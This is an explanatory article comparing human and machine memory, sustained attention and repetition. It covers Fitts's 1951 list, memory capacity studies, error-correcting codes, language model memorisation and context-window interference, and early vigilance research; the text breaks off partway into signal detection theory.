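# Machine superiority in memory, sustained attention and error-free repetition, and what it says about general intelligence

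## What is being compared when machines are said to outperform people

Computers outperform people at storing large amounts of information, working for months without a pause, and repeating a procedure without slips, all of which people find difficult or dull. Engineers and psychologists noticed this before artificial intelligence existed as a field, and many arguments about how intelligent machines are or may become still start from it. General intelligence is, roughly, competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that has this competence, usually judged against that of people. Whether an advantage in memory, attention or repetition bears on general intelligence depends in part on which machines have the advantage and how it was measured.

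Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for the general public, makes the everyday form of the claim. It credits computers with better memories, continuous work without sleep and freedom from mathematical errors, but notes that most AI systems serve very specific applications. This description is close to correct for a payroll program or a database. People now make similar remarks about quite different machines. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla, praised AI systems that write code because they never get tired or demoralised, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. He also predicted a flood of code that is "almost right, but not quite". On this account a payroll program and a coding system are equally tireless, but only the payroll program is exact. They differ because of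 how each produces its output.

### Three kinds of machine

Conventional software follows steps that people wrote. A payroll program multiplies hours by an hourly rate because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so, and the processor executes that instruction in the same way for the first payslip and the ten-thousandth. The same input gives the same output unless something breaks. Much industrial machinery, such as a bottling line, works on the same principle, with mechanical wear as an added source of failure. The everyday claim is true of these machines, but exact execution does not guarantee a correct result. If the programmer typed the wrong tax rate, the program will repeat the error on every payslip.

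Image classifiers and similar trained models work differently, because nobody writes out the steps for recognising a pedestrian. Engineers give a network of simple computing units many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. For a new image, the network converts the pixel values into a score for each label on a fixed list, and the program reports the highest-scoring label. Identical pixels normally produce the same label, so the classifier is repeatable much as conventional software is. However, no person has inspected its rule case by case, and two images that look alike to a person can receive very different labels. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes ordinary photographs in which a slight alteration changed the label from "orange"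 to "power drill".

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, give the example of a pedestrian detector. Researchers can run it through any number of trials without worrying about fatigue, but they cannot expect it to read the street sign next to the pedestrian, which a human driver does without trying. The detector, like a payroll program, is a narrow system, meaning that it performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and its users cannot turn it to others.

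A language model is a trained network that produces text. A separate program first splits the input into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and converts each token into numbers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes this conversion as lossy and links it to the trouble such systems have with spelling. During training, engineers adjust the network's weights so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Further training shapes the output towards what the developers want. What the model has learned is in its weights. They contain no table of facts that an engineer could read row by row, although the model can reproduce some passages word for word.

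The material for the current task is in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The window's size is measured in tokens. Text outside the window has no effect on the output unless a person or program puts it back in.

To produce an answer, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

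p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the formula spread the probability more evenly over the tokens. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. Many current models generate a long stretch of intermediate working before the answer, and the program ordinarily draws its tokens the same way.

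Suppose that after "17 × 24 =" the model gives the correct token, "408", a probability of 0.98, and various wrong numbers share the remaining 0.02. If the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, it will return a wrong product about twenty times in a thousand fresh runs, even though nothing has broken or changed between runs. Here 0.98 is the model's step accuracy, meaning the probability that a system carries out one step of a long procedure correctly. An operator can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the highest-scoring token. This does not help when the highest-scoring token is wrong, and a harmless change in the wording of the question can still shift the scores.

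An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output, executes any command in it (a web search, a calculation, a change to a file), adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. An agent with a calculator can therefore multiply as exactly as conventional software, but both the choice to use the calculator and the digits entered into it still come from sampled tokens. Since agents act over many steps, researchers often describe them by a time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a stated success rate (such as 50% or 80%), measured by how long a skilled person would need.

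### Fitts's list of 1951

Ten American psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, drew up a list of what people and machines each do better. The only machines available at the time had built-in rules. The psychologists were advising a government board on the future of air traffic control and wanted to know which jobs should go to people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) dates the start of research on function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines, to this list. That makes it the first systematic comparison in that field, though not necessarily the first of any kind. The eleven entries, from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), are shortened below.

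| People better | Machines better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Fast response to signals; great force under precise control |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Brief storage of information, then complete erasure |
| Long-term storage of large amounts of information, with recall of what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
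| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues divided memory between machines and people, though a present-day reader would probably expect to find all of it on the machine side. They gave short-term storage to machines because people find it hard to clear their minds of one set of data before the next arrives. They gave people long-term storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it for use beyond the current task, less because of how much people can store than because of how well they retrieve what is relevant. An experienced controller in an unprecedented emergency can draw on earlier cases that partly resemble it, and the machines of the time were poor at such selective recall. Fitts and colleagues traced human judgement largely to this kind of memory. Psychologists today would also distinguish working memory, the ability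 to hold and manipulate information over seconds while doing a task. A machine could easily outperform people on capacity and still do worse on selective recall, so anyone making a claim about "memory" needs to specify which of these abilities they mean.

Monitoring is not among the eleven entries, but the report discusses it at length. In tasks with long periods of inactivity, people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. The psychologists concluded that machines should monitor people, the reverse of the common view at the time. They were describing a weakness in sustained attention, or vigilance, which is the ability to keep detecting rare or relevant events over a long period. The decline in people's detection performance over the course of a monitoring task is now called the vigilance decrement. The psychologists gave their practical advice firmly but were more careful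 about the evidence, noting that people did monitor electrical substations and listing the claim about human monitors among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

Fitts and colleagues were less hesitant about repetition. Machines make fewer errors in routine work, their output is more uniform than any person's, and they do not get bored. Even so, Fitts and colleagues did not treat machines as infallible. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely when overloaded during disasters, and informed opinion held that human operators would have put at least some calls through. Automatic equipment also needs people to maintain and calibrate it, so some of the human error that automation removes from operation returns in maintenance, where a calibration mistake can do as much harm as an operator's mistake.

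The entries in favour of people rest largely on one premise. The psychologists wrote that a machine has only the flexibility its designer built into it and will try only as many solutions as the designer planned. People, by contrast, can improvise. They can also reason inductively, forming a new general principle from a mass of observations, which no machine of the time could do. The premise described every machine in use in 1951, and it still describes most conventional software. It fits language models badly, because nobody planned the particular solutions that training makes available to them. The psychologists allowed for something like this when they compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what later ones would do. Engineers have since argued at length over whether such a list should decide who does which job, but that dispute is mostly not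 about whether the entries are correct.

### What makes a comparison fair

Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Modern claims usually rest on test scores, which look firmer but still depend on several choices that the testers make in advance. These choices are not always reported with the published claims.

People and machines should be compared on the same task under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical instructions, response format and access to tools, and the same worked examples if there are any. Comparisons often do not meet this standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to studies in which the human participants received instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the models received no examples. It also cites a base model, one without the later training that shapes its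 responses, that could not answer a psychological test in the required format. But the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers showed the relevant ability.

Firestone describes this using the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. He recommends that testers put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, or adapt the task to each so that such constraints do not decide the result.

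This advice is difficult to apply to memory and attention. Firestone treats limited working memory as a constraint that hides people's knowledge of grammar when they stumble over long, convoluted sentences. Cowley and colleagues likewise tell researchers to limit how much participants must remember and to remove unnecessary causes of fatigue. These steps are sensible in a test of grammar or object recognition, but they would remove what is being studied in a test of whether machines outlast people, and Cowley and colleagues accordingly make an exception for research on highly fatiguing tasks. A person's limits of memory and attention can thus be a nuisance in one study and the result in another. Much of the disagreement over what machine superiority means arises because some speakers treat these limits as a nuisance and others treat them as the result.

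A claim that a machine is "better than people" also needs to specify which people. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim that an image classifier had surpassed human performance, which was based on a single human annotator. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured human scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, notes that its averages show how a paid internet worker typically does at the given rate of pay, and that different pay or time pressure might have changed them. Burnell and colleagues propose using a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education. One can then report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms. Comparing the system with a trained expert or record holder can give a different result. For example, a program that stores five hundred digits far outperforms the median adult but loses to a memory champion who has learned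 several thousand.

The last choice is whether to test the model alone or with its tools, which can change the result. A test might ask for the date on which Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, 7 June 1494. If neither side may search the web, the question compares what a person remembers from school or reading with what the model retained from training. Few adults would know the day, but a large language model quite possibly would, as might a historian of the period. If only the model may search, its answers should improve, especially on obscure dates, but as Burnell and colleagues observe of a similar case, the test then measures the ability to search rather than memory. If the person may use the same search engine, the gap in accuracy should nearly close, because almost anyone who can type the query will find the date, and the remaining difference is mostly in speed.

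Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the model's tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the model with those tools. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and they ask that human participants at least receive the same tools. The whole system seems the right thing to test for a claim about who should do a job. A claim about memory as an ability is harder to support with such a test, since a search engine would make almost any model or person connected to it appear to have the same memory.

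It also matters how often the machine succeeds. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts a definition by Harding and Sharadin: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One correct run of a payroll calculation is good evidence about the next run on the same input, much better evidence than one correct run of a language model. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at the same task can give very different results, particularly when the task has many steps. A fair report therefore gives a success rate over many runs and some measure of how much people vary on the same task.

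Even a careful comparison covers only one ability at a time. Burnell and colleagues propose ten abilities, including memory and attention, and would plot how a system performs on each relative to the human sample. Current AI systems usually have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A database would be an extreme case, with exact recall of its stored contents and no measurable ability in areas such as planning or social understanding.

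## How much people and machines remember, and how well they use it

A database returns exactly what its users stored in it, but people need more from a memory than exact recall. A hospital ward's records, for example, should hold every reading the nurses take (capacity), return each reading unaltered (fidelity) and still do so in ten years (retention). A doctor puzzled by a rash may want to find an earlier patient with a similar one without remembering a name or a date (retrieval by meaning). When the doctor changes a dose, the new dose must replace the old one (updating), and anyone treating the patient today must be able to ignore last year's doses (useful forgetting). A store can be excellent on some of these six properties and poor on others. Language models are harder to compare because they have three stores with different strengths: the weights, the context window, and any notes or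 databases that a surrounding program lets them use.

### What people hold in mind and what they keep

The familiar figure of seven items for human short-term memory comes from George Miller, who in 1956 summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person treats as one unit. The digits 1 9 4 5 1 9 6 9 are eight chunks to someone who reads them singly, and two to someone who sees the years 1945 and 1969. According to Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Miller meant the seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan reviewed a wide variety of experiments and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks. He discusses the possibility that this limit applies to the focus of attention, while other temporary stores lose their contents over time rather than for lack of room. Some psychologists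 doubt that people have separate temporary stores at all.

Nobody can convert four chunks of working memory into bytes, because a chunk may be a single digit or a whole chess opening. Still, a spreadsheet that recalculates ten thousand cells processes far more information than anyone can hold in mind while doing a task.

In *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber tested long-term memory by showing people 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each. They then presented photographs in pairs, one old and one new, and asked which the person had seen. People chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even up to three days later. Accuracy changed little when the viewing time was cut to one second or when the orientation of the pictures was reversed in the test.

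Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, went further. Five students looked at 2,000 slides a day for five days, at five seconds a slide, and took the test straight after the last session. In 160 pairs they made 27.2 errors on average, so they were right 83 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered nothing would be right half the time by guessing. Standing therefore assumed that for every error there was also one lucky guess, and removed both:

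items retained = S × (T − 2E) / T = 10,000 × (160 − 54.4) / 160 = 6,600

Here S is the number of pictures shown, T the number of test pairs and E the number of errors. Students remembered words less well than pictures, retaining about 615 of 1,000 dictionary words after two days, against 770 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and 880 of 1,000 striking ones. Standing found no ceiling within the range he tested. For ordinary photographs, the number retained followed a power law with an exponent of 0.93, so people shown ten times as many pictures remembered about 8.5 times as many. Extrapolating the curve for striking pictures, he estimated that people would retain 731,400 out of a million. That estimate is a curiosity, since a million is a thousand times the size of the largest set of striking pictures he showed anyone.

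These tests did not measure how much people remembered about each picture. The two photographs in a pair usually differed a great deal, so someone who remembered only that there had been a wedding could still choose correctly. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the choice harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. They showed participants 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours and asked them to remember every detail. Participants chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time when the new picture showed a kind of object that had not appeared before, 87.6 per cent when it showed a different object of the same kind, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They did not know in advance which objects or details would be tested. During the viewing they also watched for repeated pictures,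 and they caught about 80 per cent of repeats even when 1,023 other pictures had come in between.

Brady and colleagues converted these scores into bits using a simple model in which every picture gets a random code and a memory error occurs when two pictures share one. The scores imply a code of 17.8 bits per object, or about 5.6 kilobytes for all 2,500 objects, which is less than an ordinary phone photo takes up. This is not an estimate of what the brain can hold, because the codes act like addresses and contain nothing about what an object looks like. Brady and colleagues point out that measuring true capacity would require knowing how the brain encodes images. Few people could list the 2,500 objects from memory, but a recognition test puts the right answer on the screen, and the figure shows how little information a person needs to retain to do well on one.

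The design also favoured the participants because nearly all the objects were of different kinds and so interfered little with one another. Outside such experiments, human memory is less impressive. Brady and colleagues mention studies in which people failed to notice that the person they were talking to had changed, and others in which an experimenter's suggestions altered what people later reported having seen. A witness who hears about broken glass after a car accident may sincerely remember seeing some. People partly rebuild a scene when they recall it, using general knowledge and things they learned afterwards, and they usually cannot tell which parts they added.

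### How storage systems keep data exact

Digital storage needs error correction to be exact, because electrical interference, cosmic rays and defective cells change bits in memory chips. Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) addressed such errors because large computing machines had to carry out a very large number of operations without a single error in the final result. His solution was to store a few redundant bits, chosen so that the pattern of disagreement among them shows which bit is wrong.

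The best-known small code stores four bits of data in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit belongs to a group of four positions, and the encoder sets it so that the group contains an even number of ones.

| Check bit | Its group | Stored bits for data 1011 | Bits after position 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) |
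| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (even) | 1, 1, 0, 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (even) | 0, 0, 0, 1 (odd) |

For the data 1011, the encoder stores 0110011. Suppose a cosmic ray flips the bit in position 6. When the memory controller next reads the word, it finds an odd number of ones in groups 2 and 4 and an even number in group 1. It adds the labels of the groups that failed, 2 + 4 = 6, to get the position of the error, and flips that bit back. This works for every position because no two positions belong to the same combination of groups.

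If each bit flips independently with a probability of one in a thousand, four unprotected bits contain an error about 4,000 times in a million. The seven-bit word fails only when at least two bits flip, which happens about 21 times in a million. When exactly two bits flip, the controller adds a third error. For example, if positions 3 and 6 flip, groups 1 and 4 fail, so the controller flips position 5, leaving three of the four data bits wrong. Engineers therefore usually add one more check bit over the whole word, so that the controller can recognise a double error and report it instead of trying to correct it.

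Errors in real computer memory are not independent. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) reports that about 23 per cent of faults in one type of server memory affect several bits. Stronger error-correcting codes can handle many of these faults by treating all the bits from one chip as a unit.

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* reports how often memory errors occurred in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines and over 8 per cent of the memory modules had at least one error that the codes could correct. In 1.3 per cent of machines a year, an error was too large to correct, and Google's practice was to shut the machine down and replace the module. Many of the machines also had a scrubber, a circuit that reads through idle memory and repairs single-bit errors before more accumulate.

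Newer figures for memory error rates vary widely with the hardware. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) cite 0.07 errors per device per month in ByteDance's ordinary server memory and 35 in an older generation of the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. They warn that differences between the platforms prevent a controlled comparison. They also cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 processors, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average.

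Disks can also return wrong data without reporting a fault. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, examined records from 1.53 million drives over 41 months. The storage systems kept a checksum, a short number computed from a block's contents, with every block of data and checked the block against it at every read. They found at least one mismatch on 0.86 per cent of the cheaper drives and 0.065 per cent of the more expensive ones. Usually the system could rebuild the block from redundant data on other drives. However, 8 per cent of the mismatches were found while a system was already rebuilding lost data, when the redundant data it needed might have been gone.

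The claim that computers do not forget is therefore true only of systems that someone maintains. If a disk is left in a drawer, nothing checks it for errors and there is no second copy to restore from. With maintenance, conventional storage can keep data unchanged for decades, and adding drives increases its capacity.

A program that stored a checksum of each of the 2,560 photographs in Standing and colleagues' picture test would recognise every one, provided that the test files were identical to the originals. If the experimenters mirrored the pictures, every checksum would change and the program would recognise none of them, whereas the human participants hardly noticed the difference. A programmer who expected mirrored pictures could easily allow for them, and then for cropped or darkened ones, but a doctor trying to recall a similar rash cannot specify in advance what will count as similar.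 Fitts and colleagues assigned long-term storage to people because people can recall selectively in this way. They credited machines with complete erasure, which conventional software still has. Writing a new dose into a field removes the old one from that field, and later reads return only the new dose.

### What the weights of a language model hold

Language models retrieve information by meaning much more readily. A user can describe the plot of a half-remembered novel and often get the title. Researchers have tried to measure how much information these models' weights contain.

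A model can give a correct answer without having stored it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can complete a sum that was not in its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining memorisation through compression. A string of 100 random bits takes 100 bits to write down. A compression program with access to a model can use shorter codes for strings to which the model assigns a high probability, so that a string of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the trained model gives the random string a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the program needs only 20 bits, so the model's weights must contain the other 80.

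Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and added up the bits saved in encoding the whole dataset. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Doubling the number of binary digits used to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers put the training text for one such model at about 7 terabytes, some two thousand times as much, so the weights cannot contain all of it word for word.

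The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter should not be treated as a constant. The models whose capacity Morris and colleagues tabulated had between about 80,000 and 7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter when models learned random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it, cites about 2 bits per parameter from work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented facts. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. Across these results, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at a few bits for each.

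The weights are ordinary data and easy to copy exactly, but they depend on error correction more than most files do. In a common number format, flipping one bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues removed error correction and flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Its score on a multiple-choice test dropped noticeably at one wrong bit in ten billion, and at one in a billion it did no better than guessing. The model's weights fill about 128 billion bits, so these rates correspond to about 13 and 128 wrong bits in the weights.

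A language model can still produce false recall when its weights are perfectly preserved. If someone asks a database for the birth date of an engineer who is not in it, the query returns nothing. A language model asked the same question still computes a probability for every token, and after the words "was born on" the likely tokens are all dates. It may then give a wrong date that fits the engineer's period. Researchers call this confabulation or hallucination. Further training can make a model more likely to answer that it does not know, but that answer comes from the same weights, so the model can still give a wrong date or say it does not know a date it could have given correctly. This partly resembles the case of the witness and the broken glass, because in both cases general knowledge fills a gap and the result looks the same as a true memory.

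Updating a model's knowledge is also awkward. No single weight holds the name of a country's prime minister, so after an election an engineer cannot overwrite the name like a field in a database. The weights do not decay with time, so the model will keep giving the former prime minister's name until someone retrains it or puts the new name in its context window.

### Why one planted sentence is easier than many scattered facts

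The context window contains the actual text, which suggests that a model can recall it perfectly. Developers often support this impression with a test in which they hide one sentence in a very long document and ask about it. For example, they might hide "The code for the blue locker is 7418" in a document about whales. To produce each token of the answer, the network compares the current position with every earlier one and gives each a match score. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, using the same exponential formula that turns token scores into probabilities, and combines information from the earlier positions according to their shares. This operation is called attention, though it has little to do with the human ability of that name.

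Some invented scores show why the locker code is easy to find. If the locker sentence has a score of 12 and ten thousand other positions have a score of 0, the locker sentence receives 94 per cent of the total. Now suppose the document also records twenty earlier codes for the same locker, each with a score of 11.5 because it matches the question almost as well. The latest code's share falls to 8 per cent, and the old codes take up nearly all the rest. A real model performs many such comparisons in many layers and can learn to use the order of the entries, so the effect is less severe. But length is not the only source of difficulty, since twenty similar entries reduced the latest code's share more than ten thousand irrelevant ones did.

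Questions that depend on scattered facts are harder. To list every patient whose dose rose after a fall, a model has to find each fall and each dose change, match them by patient and check the order of events. The relevant passages may not contain any of the words in the question. The chance of missing something also grows with the number of facts. If a model has a 98 per cent chance of finding each of twenty necessary facts, and the misses are independent, it finds all twenty only about 67 per cent of the time.

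Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, isolated the effect of similar entries with a test adapted from psychological research on proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts recall of later material. The models read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", which gave each of 46 categories a new value between 3 and 400 times, in random order. They then had to give the last value for every category. The answers are easy to find, because the instructions name the categories and the answer is always the most recent entry for its category.

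Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates the largest models still did fairly well, while the mid-sized ones, with one exception, had dropped from perfect scores to zero. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. Accuracy fell in the same way when Wang and Sun varied the interference but kept the input length constant. Models with more parameters resisted interference better, but a longer context window didn't help. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only a little. When all the updates for one category came before those for the next, the models stayed near perfect up to some threshold and then failed abruptly.

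People also suffer from interference, but Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which the interference levelled off after a certain point, apparently because people detach the outdated value before they take in the new one. The evidence suggests that performance declines differently in people and machines, but it doesn't show that people would score higher on the same task. With a working memory of about four chunks, hardly anyone could keep track of 46 changing categories without taking notes.

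The models in this test date from the first half of 2025. Larger models did better, so scores in late 2026 are probably higher, but researchers still treated the problem as open. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes retrieval failures well inside the context window that worsen as competing information increases, and attributes them to the design of attention. Every entry takes part in every comparison, and the network has no separate way to switch off an outdated one. It can give that entry a small share of attention, but the entry stays in the window and competes again at the next token unless the surrounding program deletes the old text.

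### What notes and databases restore

A programmer would handle the 46-category test with a table of 46 cells, overwriting each cell as new values arrived. An agent with a spreadsheet can do the same. It reads each entry, issues a command to update the matching cell, and at the end reads the table back into its context window, which now contains the 46 current values and none of the old ones. If the agent issues every command correctly, the interference disappears.

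Many agents now keep files or databases of this kind, which supply much of the memory the model lacks. They can hold a practically unlimited amount of text, return it unchanged, and keep it after the context window is emptied, so an agent can read on Monday what it wrote on Friday. Programs can also search these notes by meaning, so that a search for "reimbursement" can find a note that mentions only "refunds". A trained network converts each note into a list of numbers, and notes on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the search query in the same way, and the program fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's.

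Searching by similarity can miss relevant notes, though. Suppose an assistant's notes include the sentence "Ana carries an adrenaline injector", and the user asks for a recipe for a dinner with Ana. The note matters if the recipe contains peanuts, because people carry such injectors for severe allergies. A search for peanut recipes may miss it because it doesn't mention food. A friend of Ana's would probably think of the injector unprompted. The assistant could find the note by searching for everything about Ana, but it would first have to come up with that search.

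Writing notes raises the same problem, because a person or program has to decide during the work what will be useful later. If the agent adds new notes without deleting old ones, a search for a customer's delivery address may put three addresses in the context window and cause the interference that the notes were supposed to prevent. A wrong note is worse than a wrong sentence in a single answer, because it is stored unchanged and the agent may rely on it for weeks.

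External notes also don't change the model's skills. A trainee who keeps a notebook for a year usually needs it less by the end, because practice has changed how she works. An agent can record that a method failed and read the note next time, but its weights stay the same however many tasks it does, unless someone retrains the model.

### Learning after training

Continual learning is the ability to acquire and retain new knowledge after the main training without losing old knowledge, as a person can learn a new telephone number without getting worse at French. The obvious method is to continue training the model on new material. But all of a model's knowledge shares the same weights, so the adjustments that store new facts can damage old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

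Engineers reduce this risk by leaving the original weights alone and training a small additional set, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the storage capacity of one common type by training adapters on random sequences. With the largest pretrained model tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, adapters stored up to 2 bits per adapter parameter, and the true capacity may be higher because training was short. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters would hold at least 2.5 megabytes.

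On several smaller models, however, the measured amount fell to zero when the adapter had to learn the largest set of sequences. With too much material and too little time, the adapter learned what the sequences had in common, which made even unseen random sequences easier to encode, but it learned no single training sequence well enough for the measure to count it. The method also measures only storage. A model that has memorised a new tax rule in this sense might still fail to apply it to a client's accounts.

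*Learning to Forget* proposes a different approach, a consolidation process modelled on sleep and intended to stop old entries from interfering with new ones. In 2026, both lines of work were still limited to small experiments and proposals. Developers can add knowledge to a finished model, but they do so in a separate training run, with people choosing the material and checking the result. A new employee, by contrast, picks up the habits of an office in a month. The need for a separate training run also helps explain why leading language models scored zero for long-term storage on a 2025 test of general intelligence, even though their weights contain more facts than any person knows. By late 2026, the usual substitute for continual learning was still a long context window combined with external notes.

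### A verdict on each property

Conventional storage has the advantage on four of the six properties, but running on the same hardware does not give language models all four advantages.

| Property | Who does best | How language models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Conventional storage, for any amount that someone is willing to pay for | The weights hold a few bits per parameter, far less than the training text; notes remove the limit |
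| Fidelity | Conventional storage with error correction | The weights produce plausible false recall, as people do; text in the context window is exact, but the answer drawn from it may not be |
| Retention | Conventional storage that someone maintains | The weights do not fade; the context window lasts only as long as the program keeps it |
| Retrieval by meaning | People and language models, both well ahead of exact matching; no test described here ranks one above the other | Good when the question resembles the stored text, weaker when relevance depends on an inference or on many scattered facts |
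| Updating | Conventional storage, by overwriting | Poor in the weights, unreliable in the context window under interference, good in a well-kept table |
| Useful forgetting | Probably people, who can set aside outdated values | No equivalent inside the context window; a program has to delete the text |

The entry on forgetting is the least secure, because researchers disagree about whether losing detail is useful. Brady and colleagues argue that keeping detail is valuable because a person who has stored a great deal of what she saw can later form a general idea from all of it, without having to decide at the time what will matter. Experiments by Morris and colleagues on ordinary text support the other side. Their models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. They memorised less and began to learn patterns that also applied to new text only when there was more data than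 they could hold. The two positions are compatible, since a network that runs out of room during training is in a different situation from a person who forgets something already learned. But having enough room to memorise every example did not help these models learn the general pattern.

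## Sustained attention and working without fatigue

Three years before Fitts and colleagues advised that machines should monitor people, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published measurements of how quickly people's watchfulness declines. The Royal Air Force had asked him to study a wartime problem among radar operators, who flew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched a screen for the blips that revealed German submarines. The operators were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on.

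### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the operator's job. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the participant had to report it. Double jumps came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred moves, so a two-hour watch contained about 72 of them. A double jump was easy to spot for a participant who was still looking when it came.

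Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored it completely. Some participants also had to wait for a telephone call while they watched, which made them perform worse overall. Their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. The encouragement may not have caused the improvement, since Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

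Later researchers found similar declines with lights, tones and vibrations, but disagreed about their size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to additional eye fatigue. He also criticized the evidence because most experimenters had given participants very little practice, and many had averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance fell fastest.

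Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the familiar curve of declining attention, steep at first and then flatter, fits groups well but often fits individuals poorly. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical objection that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to watch something pointless. They reply that drivers of partly automated cars and people on military surveillance show similar declines. The objection still partly applies to some jobs. Klösch, Zeitlhofer and Ipsiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, point out that air traffic controllers now deal with a continuous stream of information, which is very different from waiting for a pointer to jump.

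### Missing a signal and being reluctant to report it

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be seeing less, or may have become less willing to report doubtful cases. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities by also counting false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the basic model, in which each event gives the watcher some evidence that a signal is present. Signals usually give more evidence than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion.

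Let H be the hit rate (the share of signals that the watcher reports) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals that the watcher reports as signals). Then:

sensitivity d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

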